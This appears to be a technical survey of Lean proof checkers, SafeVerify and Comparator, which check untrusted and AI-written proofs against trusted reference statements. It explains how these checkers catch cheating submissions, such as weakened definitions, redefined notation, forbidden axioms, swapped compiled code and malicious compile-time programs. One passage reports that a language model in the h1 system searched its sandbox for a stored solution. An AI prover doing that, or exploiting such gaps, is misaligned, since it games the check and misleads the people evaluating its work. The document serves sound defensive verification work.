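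An inductive type is defined by a list of constructors, which are the ways to build its elements, and has no body. A reference about a game might declare `inductive Move | left | right` and ask for a proof that a player wins against every sequence of moves. If the submission leaves out `right`, `Move` still has the same name and type, but the theorem becomes much easier, so the constructors have to match. Lean also derives a recursor, the type's induction principle, from the constructors. The recursor needs no separate comparison if the kernel has regenerated it.

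The older SafeVerify source collects only theorems and definitions from the target file, so it does not compare the inductive type `Move` directly. It would probably still detect the missing constructor, because Lean generates helper definitions for each inductive type, such as `Move.casesOn`, whose type has one case per constructor. The current *SafeVerify* README lists inductive types, constructors and recursors among the kinds the tool distinguishes.

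The pseudocode includes the constants that the kernel treats specially because the kernel does not always compute by unfolding definitions. It adds two large numerals with a fast built-in routine, which is correct only if `Nat.add` has its usual definition. Lean normally takes such constants from the prelude, the part of the core library that it loads automatically. In October 2025 Böving described a remaining gap, in which a submission alters a part of the prelude that its proof uses and the statement does not. Böving thought such an attack unlikely and suggested running a second kernel as well. According to the current README, the comparison always includes the core declarations with special meaning to the kernel, and both files must import the default prelude, so at least for these constants the gap no longer exists.

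### Why a match and a checked proof establish the reference theorem

Suppose the comparison succeeds for a theorem `foo` with type `T`, the kernel has rechecked every constant in the submission, and the proof uses only permitted axioms. Someone who has read only the reference wants to conclude that `T`, as the reference defines it, has a proof.

The closure contains everything that can affect the meaning of `T`, since unfolding `T` never leads to a constant outside the closure. If the two closures agree, `T` is the same proposition in both environments. The submission may contain other definitions and lemmas, and its proof of `T` may use them.

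Differences outside the closure and the special constants do not matter. We can start with a clean environment that holds only the closure and the special constants, and add the submission's other constants in their original order, renaming any whose name clashes with something else in the reference. The kernel's verdict on a constant depends on its terms and the constants they mention. The mentioned constants are already present in the same form, so the kernel accepts each new constant as it did in the submission. The last one is `foo`, a proof of `T`. The reference's author could therefore have reached the same result by adding lines to the reference file.

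The added constants do not make Lean's logic any stronger. A definition can be replaced by its body wherever it occurs, and a lemma by its proof. New inductive types cannot be eliminated this way, but Lean's rules allow them in any environment, so anyone who trusts Lean already accepts them. Axioms do add strength, so both tools keep a list of permitted ones. Each axiom on the list must also have its usual statement, or a submission could use the name `propext` for a stronger assumption. In an error log that Hanson posted in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Comparator exports the three standard axioms from the Challenge file together with the target theorem, which suggests that it compares them too.

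This is an informal argument. Carneiro thought a formal version would be hard to write for SafeVerify. He considered its README a reasonable description of what the program does, but by a specification he meant one "sufficient to convince someone that the result is sound". Rute offered an outline in which the submission's environment contains every constant in the reference, each constructed the same way except where the reference has `sorry`. He agreed that nobody can discuss correctness without a shared specification, but the thread did not produce one.

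The exception for `sorry` is probably the hard part. If the reference leaves a definition open, the submitted body contributes to the meaning of the theorem, and the argument above no longer applies because the closures are meant to differ. GasStationManager considered this the intended behaviour for problems that ask for a program together with a proof about it. SafeVerify's exception also covers definitions that depend on `sorry` indirectly. If a complete function `g` calls a function `f` that contains `sorry`, the submission may change the body of `g` too. A specification would have to define which proposition a passing verdict establishes in such a case.

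### Syntactic and definitional equality

The pseudocode uses the word "differ" but does not specify how alike two terms must be to count as the same. Syntactic equality requires the same parts in the same arrangement. Definitional equality, which the kernel tests, also holds between some terms that are built differently.

Syntactic equality allows bound variables to be renamed. Lean's terms refer to a bound variable by its position, and the ordinary equality test ignores its name, so `∀ n : Nat, n + 0 = n` and `∀ m : Nat, m + 0 = m` count as the same. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) mentions tolerance of renamed variables as an advantage of definitional over structural comparison, but SafeVerify's structural test has it too. The names of universe parameters do count, so a submission that writes `v` where the reference has `u` should fail, even though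 the mathematics is the same.

Definitional equality would be just as sound, because in Lean's logic a proof of a proposition is also a proof of every proposition definitionally equal to it. *ProofBridge* (2025), a system for translating theorems and proofs from English into Lean, also considers propositional equality, where Lean accepts a proof that the two statements are equal. This is too loose a test. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* points out that with the standard axiom `propext`, all true propositions are provably equal, so 2 + 2 = 4 equals Fermat's Last Theorem. A checker that looked for such a proof would also have to prove the reference statement itself. Both works use definitional equality with some limited automatic reasoning.

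The two statements are hard for a checker of untrusted proofs to compare because they are in different environments. Siddhartha Gadgil suggested `isDefEq`, Lean's function for testing definitional equality, to Prado Cunha, who replied that it did not seem to work across environments. The function takes one environment, in which a name has only one meaning. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* instead reduces each constant completely in its own environment, unfolding every definition, and compares the results. This takes little computation for a short statement about natural numbers, but could take a great deal for a theorem in analysis, because full reduction also unfolds the construction of the real numbers.

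Joseph Myers asked Böving whether Comparator checks for definitional or syntactic equality, and gave a reason for each choice. Definitional equality still holds when a changed import leads Lean to an equal instance by a different path. Syntactic equality is better if the prover has to give an answer in an exact form, such as a numeral. Böving answered that Comparator's comparison is syntactic.

### Valid proofs that a strict comparison rejects

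Myers's first case arises because Mathlib often provides several ways to obtain the same operation. It has an instance for addition on the real numbers, and Lean can also extract the same addition from the instance stating that the real numbers form a field. Which one Lean puts into a statement depends on the instances it has loaded and the order in which it tries them, so an additional import in the submission can change the choice. The two terms are equal by unfolding, but they contain different names, so a syntactic checker rejects the proof.

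Eric Wieser, who contributes to Mathlib, found an example with no change of import. Aniva (2025), in *Track checking function in Pantograph*, had announced a comparison function in Pantograph, a program through which AI systems work with Lean. Wieser asked whether it would accept a submission that adds one unused definition before the theorem. With the variables renamed, the example is:

```lean
-- reference
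theorem foo : { (m, n) | m * n < 0 } = ∅ := by sorry

-- submission
def bar := { (m, n) | m * n < 0 }
theorem foo : { (m, n) | m * n < 0 } = ∅ := by simp
```

Lean generates an auxiliary function to take apart a pair written as `(m, n)`. In the reference, this function is named `foo._match_1`. In the submission, Lean has already generated one for `bar`. As far as Wieser could tell, Lean caches these functions by content within a file, so it reuses `bar._match_1` in the statement of `foo`. The statement has the same text and meaning in both files, but a different explicit term. Pantograph rejected the proof, and Böving said that Comparator and SafeVerify would too. In Patel's thread *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (2025), Rute cited the example as evidence that all these tools are arguably too strict in edge cases.

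Wieser considered the two terms equal after aggressive unfolding, while Böving said that they were not definitionally equal and "at best provably equal". Wieser seems to be right in the sense that matters here. The two auxiliary functions have the same body, so the kernel should identify them by unfolding in an environment that contained both. But neither file contains both, which is again the difficulty of comparing across environments. Aniva later reported a method that accepts the example by unfolding every definition that does not occur in both files.

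Böving advised against such refinements because a clever trick is likely to cause trouble eventually in a trustworthy checker. For example, one of Lean's own functions for unfolding these auxiliary definitions relies on environment extensions, which are tables that Lean stores next to the constants. According to Lean's documentation, users can declare new extensions through metaprogramming. The kernel does not verify their contents. To unfold safely, a checker has to read the definition itself from the environment.

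Private helpers are another source of false rejections in SafeVerify. When a file marks a helper as private, Lean builds part of the helper's full name from the name of the file. Xin and colleagues report that SafeVerify rejects valid proofs because these names differ between the two files, while Comparator and their own checker, `verify_proof`, accept them.

Definitional equality would not prevent every false rejection either. ByteDance's Seed-Prover team compared its final proofs with the original statements up to definitional equality, and Thomas Zhu explained in the thread *Does anyone use Comparator?* that the check failed in a few cases although nobody had cheated. Zhu's example was a standard header containing `open Classical`, which makes available a general instance that decides any proposition using `Classical.choice`. An expression such as `if a = b then 1 else 0` contains an instance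 for deciding whether `a = b`. For natural numbers, Lean normally picks one that computes the answer. The classical instance has low priority, but its presence can still change which instance Lean picks. The two instances provably agree, but the kernel cannot show this by computation because `Classical.choice` is an axiom and does not compute to anything. The team inspected these cases by hand.

Someone with a rejected but honest proof can usually repair it. Rute suggested restating the theorem independently and using the original result to prove the new statement. If the statements differ only by the choice of an instance, the extra proof may be one line, and the kernel checks it like any other proof. For Wieser's example, Böving recommended keeping the statement as a definition in a separate file that the prover does not touch. Then additions to the proof file cannot affect which auxiliary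 function the statement uses.

### Asking the kernel instead of comparing

Böving's workaround is close to the design that Carneiro had proposed in May 2025, in which the reference is a named proposition. The submission imports the file that defines it and extends the same environment:

```lean
-- Reference.lean, trusted
def Reference : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, n + 0 = n

-- Submission.lean, which imports Reference.lean
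theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by rfl
```

The checking program uses the kernel to check whether `add_nothing` has the type `Reference`. The submitted theorem does not have to mention `Reference`, because the kernel unfolds the definition and compares the types up to definitional equality. The program can build this check from stored constants, without parsing any text that the submission's notation could affect.

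With this design, no one has to compare two environments or walk through a closure. Since `Reference` was compiled before the submission existed, a later instance cannot alter it. If the plus sign in the submission means multiplication, the kernel fails to match the two statements. If it means addition but comes from a new instance, the kernel unfolds the instance and accepts the proof. Wieser's example should pass, because `foo._match_1` and `bar._match_1` would be in one environment. The example with `open Classical` would still fail. Carneiro's objection to reference theorems that end in `sorry` does not apply here, because a definition of type `Prop` is not a proof that a submission could cite.

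The benchmark *Lean Eval* combines the two designs. It scores submissions with Comparator, but the Solution file is trusted and fixed, and it links to a theorem that the solver has proved elsewhere. The kernel accepts definitional differences between that theorem and the statement in the Solution file, while Comparator strictly compares two files that the solver did not write. An instance from the solver's code might still change how Lean elaborates the statement in the Solution file. Comparator would then find a mismatch and reject the submission, so the worst outcome is a false rejection.

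For problems that require both a definition and a proof, Carneiro suggested bundling the two into one object. Instead of a function with a certain property, the problem would require an element of `{ f : Nat → Nat // ∀ n, f n = n + 1 }`, which consists of a function and a proof that it has the property. A problem with several definitions and theorems would become one deeply nested object, which supports Rute's complaint about awkwardness.

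Bundling fails for some definitions that range over universe levels. A definition with a universe parameter `u` gives one function for each level. An element of a bundled type contains the function at only one level, and Lean's terms cannot quantify over levels. A theorem that uses the definition at two different levels therefore cannot be part of the bundle.

Exact matching can reject a valid disproof because of universe levels. Olšák wanted Comparator to accept disproofs of problems that turn out to be false, and Böving replied that one could write a "not" in front of the statement. This does not always work, because a statement can be false at some levels and true at others. For example, the claim that `Type u` contains a type in one-to-one correspondence with `Type 0`, the type of all types at the lowest level, is false at level 0 and true at level 1. Neither the claim nor its negation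 can therefore be proved for general `u`. A disproof has to fix `u` at 0, and then its universe parameters no longer match those in the reference.

Hanson thought it would be easy to let the solver choose the level. Böving declined to add such options without a very good reason, because a verdict from Comparator should have one clear meaning. Böving also asked that anyone who builds a more flexible tool on Comparator's code give it an unrelated name.

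## SafeVerify: comparing two compiled files

GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify with programming tasks in mind. The website Code with Proofs: the Arena uses it as the judge. Each problem there names a function and a theorem about it, and the solver supplies the code and the proof. The SafeVerify README also lists TheoremMarketplace, where smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) handle bounties for proofs. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used the tool to check some of the submitted solutions.

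Research teams also use SafeVerify to check proofs from AI provers. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a language model revises a proof until SafeVerify accepts it or the budget runs out. With GPT-5.5, the system solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used SafeVerify to score models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. In *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company Axiom published its proofs for that year's competition with a command, `lake run verify`, that runs SafeVerify on each one.

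### From two source files to a verdict

Suppose a problem asks for a function that doubles a number. The person who sets the problem writes a target file with two gaps:

```lean
def Doubles (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop := ∀ n, f n = n + n
def double : Nat → Nat := sorry
theorem double_correct : Doubles double := sorry
```

The solver copies the complete definition `Doubles` and fills in the rest:

```lean
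def Doubles (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop := ∀ n, f n = n + n
def double : Nat → Nat := fun n => 2 * n
theorem double_correct : Doubles double := fun n => Nat.two_mul n
```

SafeVerify works on .olean files, so the user has to compile both sources first. Lake is Lean's build tool, and `lake env` makes the project's libraries available to the compiler:

```
lake env lean -o target.olean target.lean
lake env lean -o submission.olean submission.lean
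lake exe safe_verify target.olean submission.olean
```

The third command runs the checker as a compiled program. The checker also runs as a script, which is how Patel used it. GasStationManager keeps separate branches for several older Lean releases.

SafeVerify first replays the target file, then the submission. In an older version of GasStationManager's source, the program reads the list of imported modules and the file's own constants from an .olean file. It loads the imported modules as a starting environment and sends the file's own constants through the kernel. If the kernel rejects a constant, the run ends with an error. All later comparisons use the replayed environments.

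SafeVerify then takes each declaration in the target and looks in the submission for one with the same name, kind and type, using the syntactic comparison described in the previous section. The theorem `double_correct` has the type `Doubles double` in both files, so it matches, and its proof may differ. The bodies of definitions must match too, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`. `Doubles` is complete in the target, so the solver can't change it, but `double` depends on `sorry`, so the solver may give it any body of the right type.

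The rest of the submission is up to the solver. Axiom's proof of problem B1 is 1,386 lines long and contains 49 theorems, but a person who trusts the checker needs to read only the target statement.

The exception for `sorry` also covers complete definitions that call `double`. To protect such a definition, the README suggests passing the unfinished function in as an argument:

```lean
def quadruple (n : Nat) : Nat := double (double n)     -- solver may change the body
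def twice (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Nat := f (f n)   -- body has to match
```

`twice` does not refer to `double`, so it does not depend on `sorry`. The problem setter can then state the intended theorem about `quadruple` as a theorem about `twice double`, and the solver cannot redefine `twice`.

SafeVerify then checks axioms. In the older source, it starts from each declaration named in the target and recursively follows the constants in its type and its body or proof to find every axiom the declaration depends on. It allows only the three standard axioms. An unfinished lemma does not cause rejection if the final proof never uses it. SafeVerify has no option to allow other axioms, but a user can edit the list in the script.

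This search uses the same code as `#print axioms`, which Rute distrusted because of past bugs. Thomas Zhu described one of these bugs in Rute's thread about a better checker. After Lean 4.19.0 changed how it elaborates files in parallel, the search silently skipped constants that were in Lean's general environment but not in the kernel's, so it could miss an axiom. Zhu added that this did not invalidate SafeVerify, because its replay leaves no such constants.

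Finally, SafeVerify rejects definitions marked `unsafe`, which may bypass Lean's type system. With the option `--disallow-partial`, it also rejects `partial` functions, which have no termination proof.

For the doubling problem, SafeVerify prints the Lean version and the names of the two files. It then reports on the replay of each file, with the number of declarations it found, and a successful run ends with this line:

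```
Finished.
```

Now suppose that another solver weakens the definition that the theorem uses:

```lean
def Doubles (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop := ∀ n, n ≤ f n
def double : Nat → Nat := fun n => n
theorem double_correct : Doubles double := fun n => Nat.le_refl n
```

This file compiles without a warning, and its theorem has exactly the expected type. The replay succeeds, because the proof is valid for the weaker property. The comparison of bodies then fails, and SafeVerify prints:

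```
Found a problem in submission.olean with declaration Doubles: definition type or value mismatch
```

The program exits with code 0 if the check passes and a nonzero code if it fails, so a script can get the result without parsing text.

### Failure messages

The README lists six ways in which a declaration can fail:

| Message | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `declaration not found in submission` | The target declares a name that the submission lacks | A theorem that Lean 4.9.0 dropped without an error, as in the DeepSeek case |
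| `kind mismatch (expected theorem, got def)` | The name exists but belongs to a different category of constant | The solver writes `def double_correct` |
| `theorem type mismatch` | The two statements are different explicit terms | A redefined plus sign, or an extra hypothesis |
| `definition type or value mismatch` | The types differ, or the bodies differ although the target's version does not depend on `sorry` | The weakened `Doubles` |
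| `opaque type or value mismatch` | The type, body or safety marking differs for an opaque constant, one whose body the kernel never unfolds | The solver gives such a constant a new body |
| `uses disallowed axioms` | The declaration rests on an axiom outside the list | A `sorry` in a lemma that the proof cites |

SafeVerify has no specific error message for a missing constructor, such as the move `right` in the previous section's game. The current version treats constructors as declarations, so it should report `Move.right` as not found.

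`--verbose` adds the expected and actual types to a mismatch message. This helps reveal an extra hypothesis, but it may not reveal a redefined plus sign, because the two types can look the same when printed. `--save` writes a JSON file that records the kind, the axioms and any failure for each declaration. The older source code stopped at the first problem it found.

SafeVerify can also reject a proof during the replay, before any of these comparisons. Patel saw this with a solution to problem A6 of the 1990 Putnam competition, which asks for the number of certain pairs of subsets. The model had used `native_decide` to count them by brute force. The kernel stopped with an error about an unknown declaration, a helper that `native_decide` had generated. The replay had probably restored the helper as a constant but without its compiled code, which the kernel of that Lean version had to execute.

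GasStationManager suggests passing a proof that uses `native_decide` first through ReplaceNativeDecide, a tool that substitutes explicit proofs for those calls, and then through SafeVerify. If the proof still contains the axioms that `native_decide` has added since Lean 4.29.0, SafeVerify's replay should succeed, but its axiom check should reject the proof.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) showed that a malformed declaration could pass SafeVerify but not Comparator. GasStationManager changed SafeVerify within hours to reject it.

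### Files that the submission imports

SafeVerify replays the constants of one file. It loads the modules that this file imports as they are. For a submission in two files, the situation looks like this:

```
Submission.lean   written by the solver, imports Helper and Mathlib   replayed
Helper.lean       written by the solver                               loaded without a check
Mathlib           installed by the person who checks                  loaded without a check
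```

Carneiro pointed out this gap. Suppose `Helper` contains a lemma whose stored proof the kernel never accepted, and `Submission` derives the required theorem from it. During the replay, the kernel looks up the lemma in the environment and relies on its stated type, so it accepts the derivation, which is correct given that lemma. The axiom check would probably detect a plain `sorry` in `Helper`, because the search follows constants into imported modules, but an invalid proof may contain no axioms.

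GasStationManager had accepted imports deliberately. The Arena receives each submission through a web form and saves it as a single temporary file in a fixed Lean installation. The solver controls no other file there, so a submission can import only libraries that the site has installed. The gap matters when the solver delivers a whole project, as AI systems increasingly do. For that case, GasStationManager suggested replaying the project's own modules too and keeping a list of trusted libraries, such as Mathlib, that need no replay. The README mentions a more thorough alternative, which is to modify the script to replay all imports, as lean4checker does with `--fresh`.

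In the thread on large AI-generated projects, Rute proposed a remedy that needs no new code, which is to run lean4checker on every module of the project and SafeVerify on the file with the final theorem. lean4checker covers the proofs in the other modules, and SafeVerify covers the statement and the axioms. GasStationManager was unsure whether checking modules separately is enough, or whether a tool has to replay them all into one environment. Carneiro explained in Rute's thread that separate checks are enough, because a successful check of a module establishes that it is correct if its imports are correct. `Helper` imports only Mathlib, so if Mathlib is correct, a successful check makes `Helper` correct, and a check of `Submission` then completes the argument. The order does not matter, so the checks can run in parallel. The files must not change between the lean4checker run and the SafeVerify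 run.

Rute turned this into a procedure for a finished project that never had a reference. Someone traces the main theorem back through the definitions it uses, copies only those into a template project with `sorry` for every proof, and reads the template. Then lean4checker runs on the full project, and SafeVerify compares each template file with its final version. Any new definition that the theorem needs has to be in the template so that someone reads it.

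Imports can be unsafe to load even if all their proofs are valid. Carneiro warned that a Lean module can contain `initialize` blocks, whose code Lean may run when another program loads the module. A checker that loads `Helper` to set up its environment could therefore run the solver's code before checking anything. The kernel does not examine this code, so a module that contains it can still pass lean4checker. A sandbox around the checker protects the machine but does not fully protect the verdict, because the solver's code would run in the checker's own process. A single-file submission avoids this form of the problem because SafeVerify reads the submission's own constants as data and loads only the installed libraries as modules.

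In September 2025, GasStationManager considered support for multiple files "very doable", asked for collaborators and found at least one volunteer. As of June 2026, however, SafeVerify still replayed only the content of the file and not its imports, according to its README. Mistral AI maintains a fork of SafeVerify. According to the company's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), which announces a language model for Lean, the fork gives the final verdict in a training environment where the model edits files in a repository and has to prove a list of target theorems. This seems to involve several files, but as of August 2026 the fork's README contained the same sentence about imports and documented no support for multiple files. The announcement does not explain how Mistral checks the other files that the model may have edited.

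### Running programs and running the compiler

SafeVerify leaves two further jobs to its users, and both concern code that a computer executes rather than terms that the kernel checks.

One goal of SafeVerify is to make sure that a verified function's compiled code matches its definition. In Lean, `implemented_by` tells the compiler to run a different function in place of a definition, and `extern` links a definition to code in another language, such as C. A solver could prove that `double` is correct and attach a replacement that always returns 0. The proof would be valid, because the kernel checks it against the definition, but the program would give wrong answers. The keyword `noncomputable` marks a definition for which Lean produces no runnable code.

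These keywords matter little for a plain theorem, as long as the axiom check excludes `native_decide`, but they matter a great deal for a website that runs the submitted functions. The README describes them as difficult to detect in .olean files and suggests scanning the source. The Arena's judging script does this, although GasStationManager called the keyword ban a hack and asked for better ideas. A submission can also evade a text search, as the FormalQualBench case showed.

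In Rute's thread on a better checker, Niels Voss doubted that any check of this kind could be complete. Relying on a running Lean program means relying on two compilers and on the hundreds of `implemented_by` and `extern` declarations in the libraries. In Voss's example, a student must write a program that returns a prime larger than a given number. The student proves by contradiction that a correct function exists, then declares a `partial` function whose type includes the correctness property. Lean only requires that this type has some element, which the student has just proved, so the function can call itself forever.

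Rute replied that the student does not need `partial`, because Mathlib's `Nat.find` turns a proof that some number exists into a search for the smallest one. GasStationManager answered that `Nat.find` at least seems to produce code that computes, but that its running time needs a separate test. SafeVerify was originally meant to reject `partial` because of this concern about endless loops. In Hanson's thread, Rute pointed out that an author may want a `partial` function inside a custom tactic, where it cannot affect the validity of the resulting proof. Most people now use SafeVerify for pure proofs, so GasStationManager made the ban optional. The README's list of checks still gives `partial` as a reason for rejection, which contradicts its section on options.

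Lean files can run arbitrary programs during elaboration, so compiling a submission to `submission.olean` may delete files, read private data or tamper with the Lean installation. SafeVerify starts only after compilation and cannot undo any damage, so its README recommends compiling in a sandbox and passing on only the .olean files.

Moalla and colleagues gave their model a Lean REPL for testing fragments of proofs, but the model also used it like a command line to search the sandbox's file system for a stored solution. No solution was stored there, and the team added a note to the prompt saying that such searches waste effort. When the model submits a file, the system compiles it and runs SafeVerify in an isolated environment.

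Adamczewski divides the work among three containers without network access. The model writes its proof in the first, where it has a command line and could alter Mathlib or the problem file. Only the submission's Lean source leaves this container, and a second container with a clean installation compiles it. The third container receives the resulting .olean file, compiles its own trusted copy of the statement and runs SafeVerify on the two compiled files. Malicious code in the submission can compromise the container that compiles it, but it cannot directly alter SafeVerify's result. Adamczewski still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between the containers.

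Adamczewski also rechecked all submissions from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with Comparator, which reads a text export of the submission instead of the .olean file. Comparator accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of resources. Future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

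## Comparator: building, exporting and replaying an untrusted proof

The Lean FRO created the Comparator repository in June 2025, a month after Rute had proposed an official checker, and Henrik Böving wrote the program. It was first intended for the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), which runs contests for AI systems on the website Kaggle and needed a trustworthy way to grade Lean proofs written by language models. The AIMO team gave feedback during development. When Böving described Comparator on Zulip in October 2025, its README still carried a warning that nobody had independently tested its defences against malicious input.

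Comparator takes two input files, the Challenge and the Solution. The Challenge contains the reference statement, and the person running the check trusts it completely. The Solution is the submission, and Böving assumed in Rute's thread that it may be "arbitrarily evil". He compared Comparator to a Lean checker by a developer of OpenBSD, an operating system known for strict security.

In the same thread, Rute asked for a way to extract a Challenge automatically from a large AI-written project, so that a human would only have to read a short file. Böving considered this a trap, because the one file that everybody trusts would then come from an untrusted source. Rute replied that many Challenges would contain mistakes anyway, and that many proofs would never have had a Challenge.

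Both things have happened. Hatfield (2026) reported in *zero-trust AI benchmark* that the language model Gemini 3 Flash had solved one of 297 open conjectures from a Google DeepMind collection of formal statements. Paul Lezeau replied that the model had proved a trivial upper bound, already in the literature, which the collection had wrongly labelled as open. Comparator would not have caught the error, because the proof did establish the formal statement. The other case came up in the comments on a LessWrong post, *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, about a proof that AI had helped to write. A commenter who had already formalised the same conjecture independently used that proof, with a little connecting code, to prove their own version and then ran the result through Comparator.

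### A minimal project

James Hanson could not work out from the documentation how to arrange the files, and in January 2026 Böving posted a complete example in Rute's thread about who uses Comparator. The theorem is modus ponens: if P holds and P implies Q, then Q holds. `Challenge.lean` states it and leaves the proof open:

```lean
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry
```

`Solution.lean` repeats the statement and supplies a proof:

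```lean
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

The project's build file, `lakefile.toml`, has to declare both files as libraries so that Lake can find them:

```toml
name = "demo"

[[lean_lib]]
name = "Challenge"

[[lean_lib]]
name = "Solution"
```

A JSON file, here `config.json`, tells Comparator what to check:

```json
{
  "theorem_names": ["mp"],
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
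  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "enable_nanoda": false,
  "permitted_axioms": ["Classical.choice", "propext", "Quot.sound"]
}
```

A module is a single Lean file. `theorem_names` lists the theorems that the Solution must prove, and the Solution may contain any number of other theorems. Comparator ignores the proof in the Challenge, so it can be `sorry`. `enable_nanoda`, a field newer than Böving's example, turns on a second kernel. Another optional field lists definitions that the prover must fill in.

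The user starts the check from the project directory:

```
lake env path/to/comparator/binary config.json
```

The Lean FRO's current documentation wraps this command in a second one to guard against a known sandbox weakness until a new Linux release fixes it.

### Building and exporting both files

Comparator first builds `Challenge.lean` with Lake inside landrun, a Linux program that restricts what another program may do. The build may read every file on the machine but write only to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its device files, and to the project's `.lake` directory, where Lake stores compiled files. The sandbox should be unnecessary here because the Challenge is trustworthy, but the Lean FRO keeps it as "additional paranoia" since it adds almost no overhead.

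Next, a program called lean4export reads `Challenge.olean` and writes its declarations out as text. It runs in a sandbox of its own, which doesn't allow writing to `.lake`. When Hanson ran the example, this line appeared in the log:

```
Exporting #[mp, propext, Quot.sound, Classical.choice] from Challenge
```

Comparator therefore requests the theorem and the permitted axioms by name, and lean4export adds everything they use, directly or indirectly.

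Comparator then repeats the build and the export for the Solution. This build needs the sandbox because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean compiles it. Since the build can't write outside `.lake` and `/dev`, it can't change `Challenge.lean`, the configuration or Comparator itself. It can still change the compiled files in `.lake`, including the compiled Challenge and usually the compiled Mathlib. But Comparator has already exported the Challenge, so a change to `Challenge.olean` can't affect that export. A change to a library file affects only the Solution's export, which Comparator then compares and rechecks.

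The sandbox protects the verdict better than it protects private files, because the build can read everything the user can. An organiser should therefore keep model solutions off the grading machine. The language model in the h1 system, for example, searched its sandbox for a stored solution.

Users who do not want to rely on landrun for the Solution can build the project elsewhere and copy over the complete `.lake` directory. Comparator then doesn't recompile the Solution. According to the documentation, obtaining the directory must not compromise the checking environment. Adamczewski's setup for SafeVerify similarly compiles in one container and checks in another.

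Comparator also detects when Lean has silently dropped a theorem, as in the DeepSeek case. When Rute asked about such crashes, Böving answered that Comparator works from the compiled Solution and does not accept a theorem that is missing from it.

### Why Comparator reads text

Lean loads an .olean file by mapping it into memory and following its pointers without checking them. This is fast and works well for files that Lean has written itself, but a manipulated file could make the loading program misbehave. If Comparator loaded `Solution.olean`, a skilled attacker might be able to make it print an acceptance regardless of the proof. lean4checker has this weakness because it assumes that the .olean files are well formed.

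lean4export takes over this risk. It runs as a separate process in a sandbox, and even if a manipulated file took control of it, it could only send Comparator a different text. Comparator would compare and recheck that text like any other. So it does not matter much whether the text is a faithful copy of `Solution.olean`. If a forged text passes every later step, it contains a valid proof of the reference statement.

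The text is simple to parse but unpleasant to read. Every part of every term gets its own entry, and the entries refer to each other by number. Lean's description of an earlier format gives this example, which takes the second component of a pair:

```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The first line assigns the number 1 to the name `Prod`, the type of pairs. The second creates expression 0, the innermost bound variable. The third creates expression 1, which extracts field 1 of expression 0. Field numbering starts at 0, so field 1 is the second component.

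The current export format is based on JSON. In the thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), Joachim Breitner mentioned its safe encoding of strings as an advantage. Hanson reported there that the export of `Nat.add_succ`, a one-line lemma about addition, has 572 lines. Böving pointed out that these include the declarations the lemma depends on.

### Comparing, checking axioms and replaying

In the fourth step, Comparator parses the two texts and applies the matching rule described earlier to each theorem in `theorem_names`. This catches changed definitions, instances, notation and hypotheses. Böving also expected it to handle submissions that use metaprogramming to change what a keyword does, because only the resulting term counts.

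The fifth step checks that the proofs use no axioms outside `permitted_axioms`. It catches `sorry`, custom axioms and, with the usual list, `native_decide`. Comparator looks for axioms in the parsed export, so it doesn't depend on the code behind `#print axioms`, as Rute had wanted.

The list also lets the person who sets the problem allow an extra assumption, such as the Riemann hypothesis. SafeVerify allows this only if users edit its script. In Hanson's log, Comparator exported all the permitted axioms from the Challenge, so the extra axiom probably has to appear there too. Comparator could then check that the Solution's axiom of that name has the same statement.

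Allowing `native_decide` in this way is a bad idea. Böving commented that it would be as exploitable as ever if someone put it on the list. With Lean 4.28.0 or earlier it would not work, because, according to the Lean Language Reference, Comparator has no access to the compiler that such a proof needs. With later versions, a user who permitted one of the tactic's generated axioms would accept the result of the calculation behind it without a check.

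In the last step, Comparator replays every declaration in the Solution's export through Lean's kernel. This catches theorems that some code added to the environment without checking them, and proofs that compiled only because the author had turned off kernel checking. The replay code comes from lean4checker.

Comparator replays the proof in its own process, whereas lean4export runs in a separate one. The documentation defends this choice on the grounds that the worst possible outcome is a kernel fault that makes the kernel accept an invalid proof, and the same fault would do the same damage in an external process. That is convincing for a single kernel, but less so when a user turns on a second one. If a fault let a proof take control of the whole process, the proof would also control the program that reports the combined verdict, and Comparator might report an acceptance without the second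 kernel's agreement.

In October 2025, the comparison, the axiom check and the call to the kernel took only 176 lines of code, not counting the sandboxing and exporting around them.

### The second kernel

nanoda is a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, independently of Lean's official C++ kernel. With `enable_nanoda` set to `true`, both kernels have to accept the Solution. The user then no longer has to assume that Lean's kernel is correct, only that at least one of the two is. An invalid proof would have to exploit faults in both at once. Since lean4export already produces a text that external kernels can read, this cost little extra work, and users can pass the same text to further kernels by hand.

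nanoda does not help with mistakes outside the kernels. If a bug in lean4export distorted the statement in the Challenge and the Solution in the same way, both kernels would correctly check the wrong theorem. The manual includes this kind of problem when it lists Comparator's "plumbing" among the remaining assumptions.

The manual for their version of Lean can easily mislead users about whether Comparator supports nanoda. The Lean 4.29 manual says that Comparator uses only the official kernel and will support others in future. Comparator's first README, from October 2025, also promised support for other kernels later. The Lean 4.32 manual and Comparator's own documentation list nanoda as an option.

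### Guarantees and assumptions

According to the documentation, a successful run guarantees that each theorem in `theorem_names` proves the same statement as in the Challenge, uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and is accepted by the Lean kernel. The guarantee holds under six assumptions. The documentation gives a reason only for the second, but the reasons for the others follow from how the steps work.

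| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The build file and everything that the Challenge imports are trustworthy | Lake reads the build file before Comparator starts. A changed definition in an import would change both statements alike, so the comparison would find no difference |
| Nobody has compiled the Solution or any other potentially hostile file in this environment before | Code in that file could have rewritten the Challenge |
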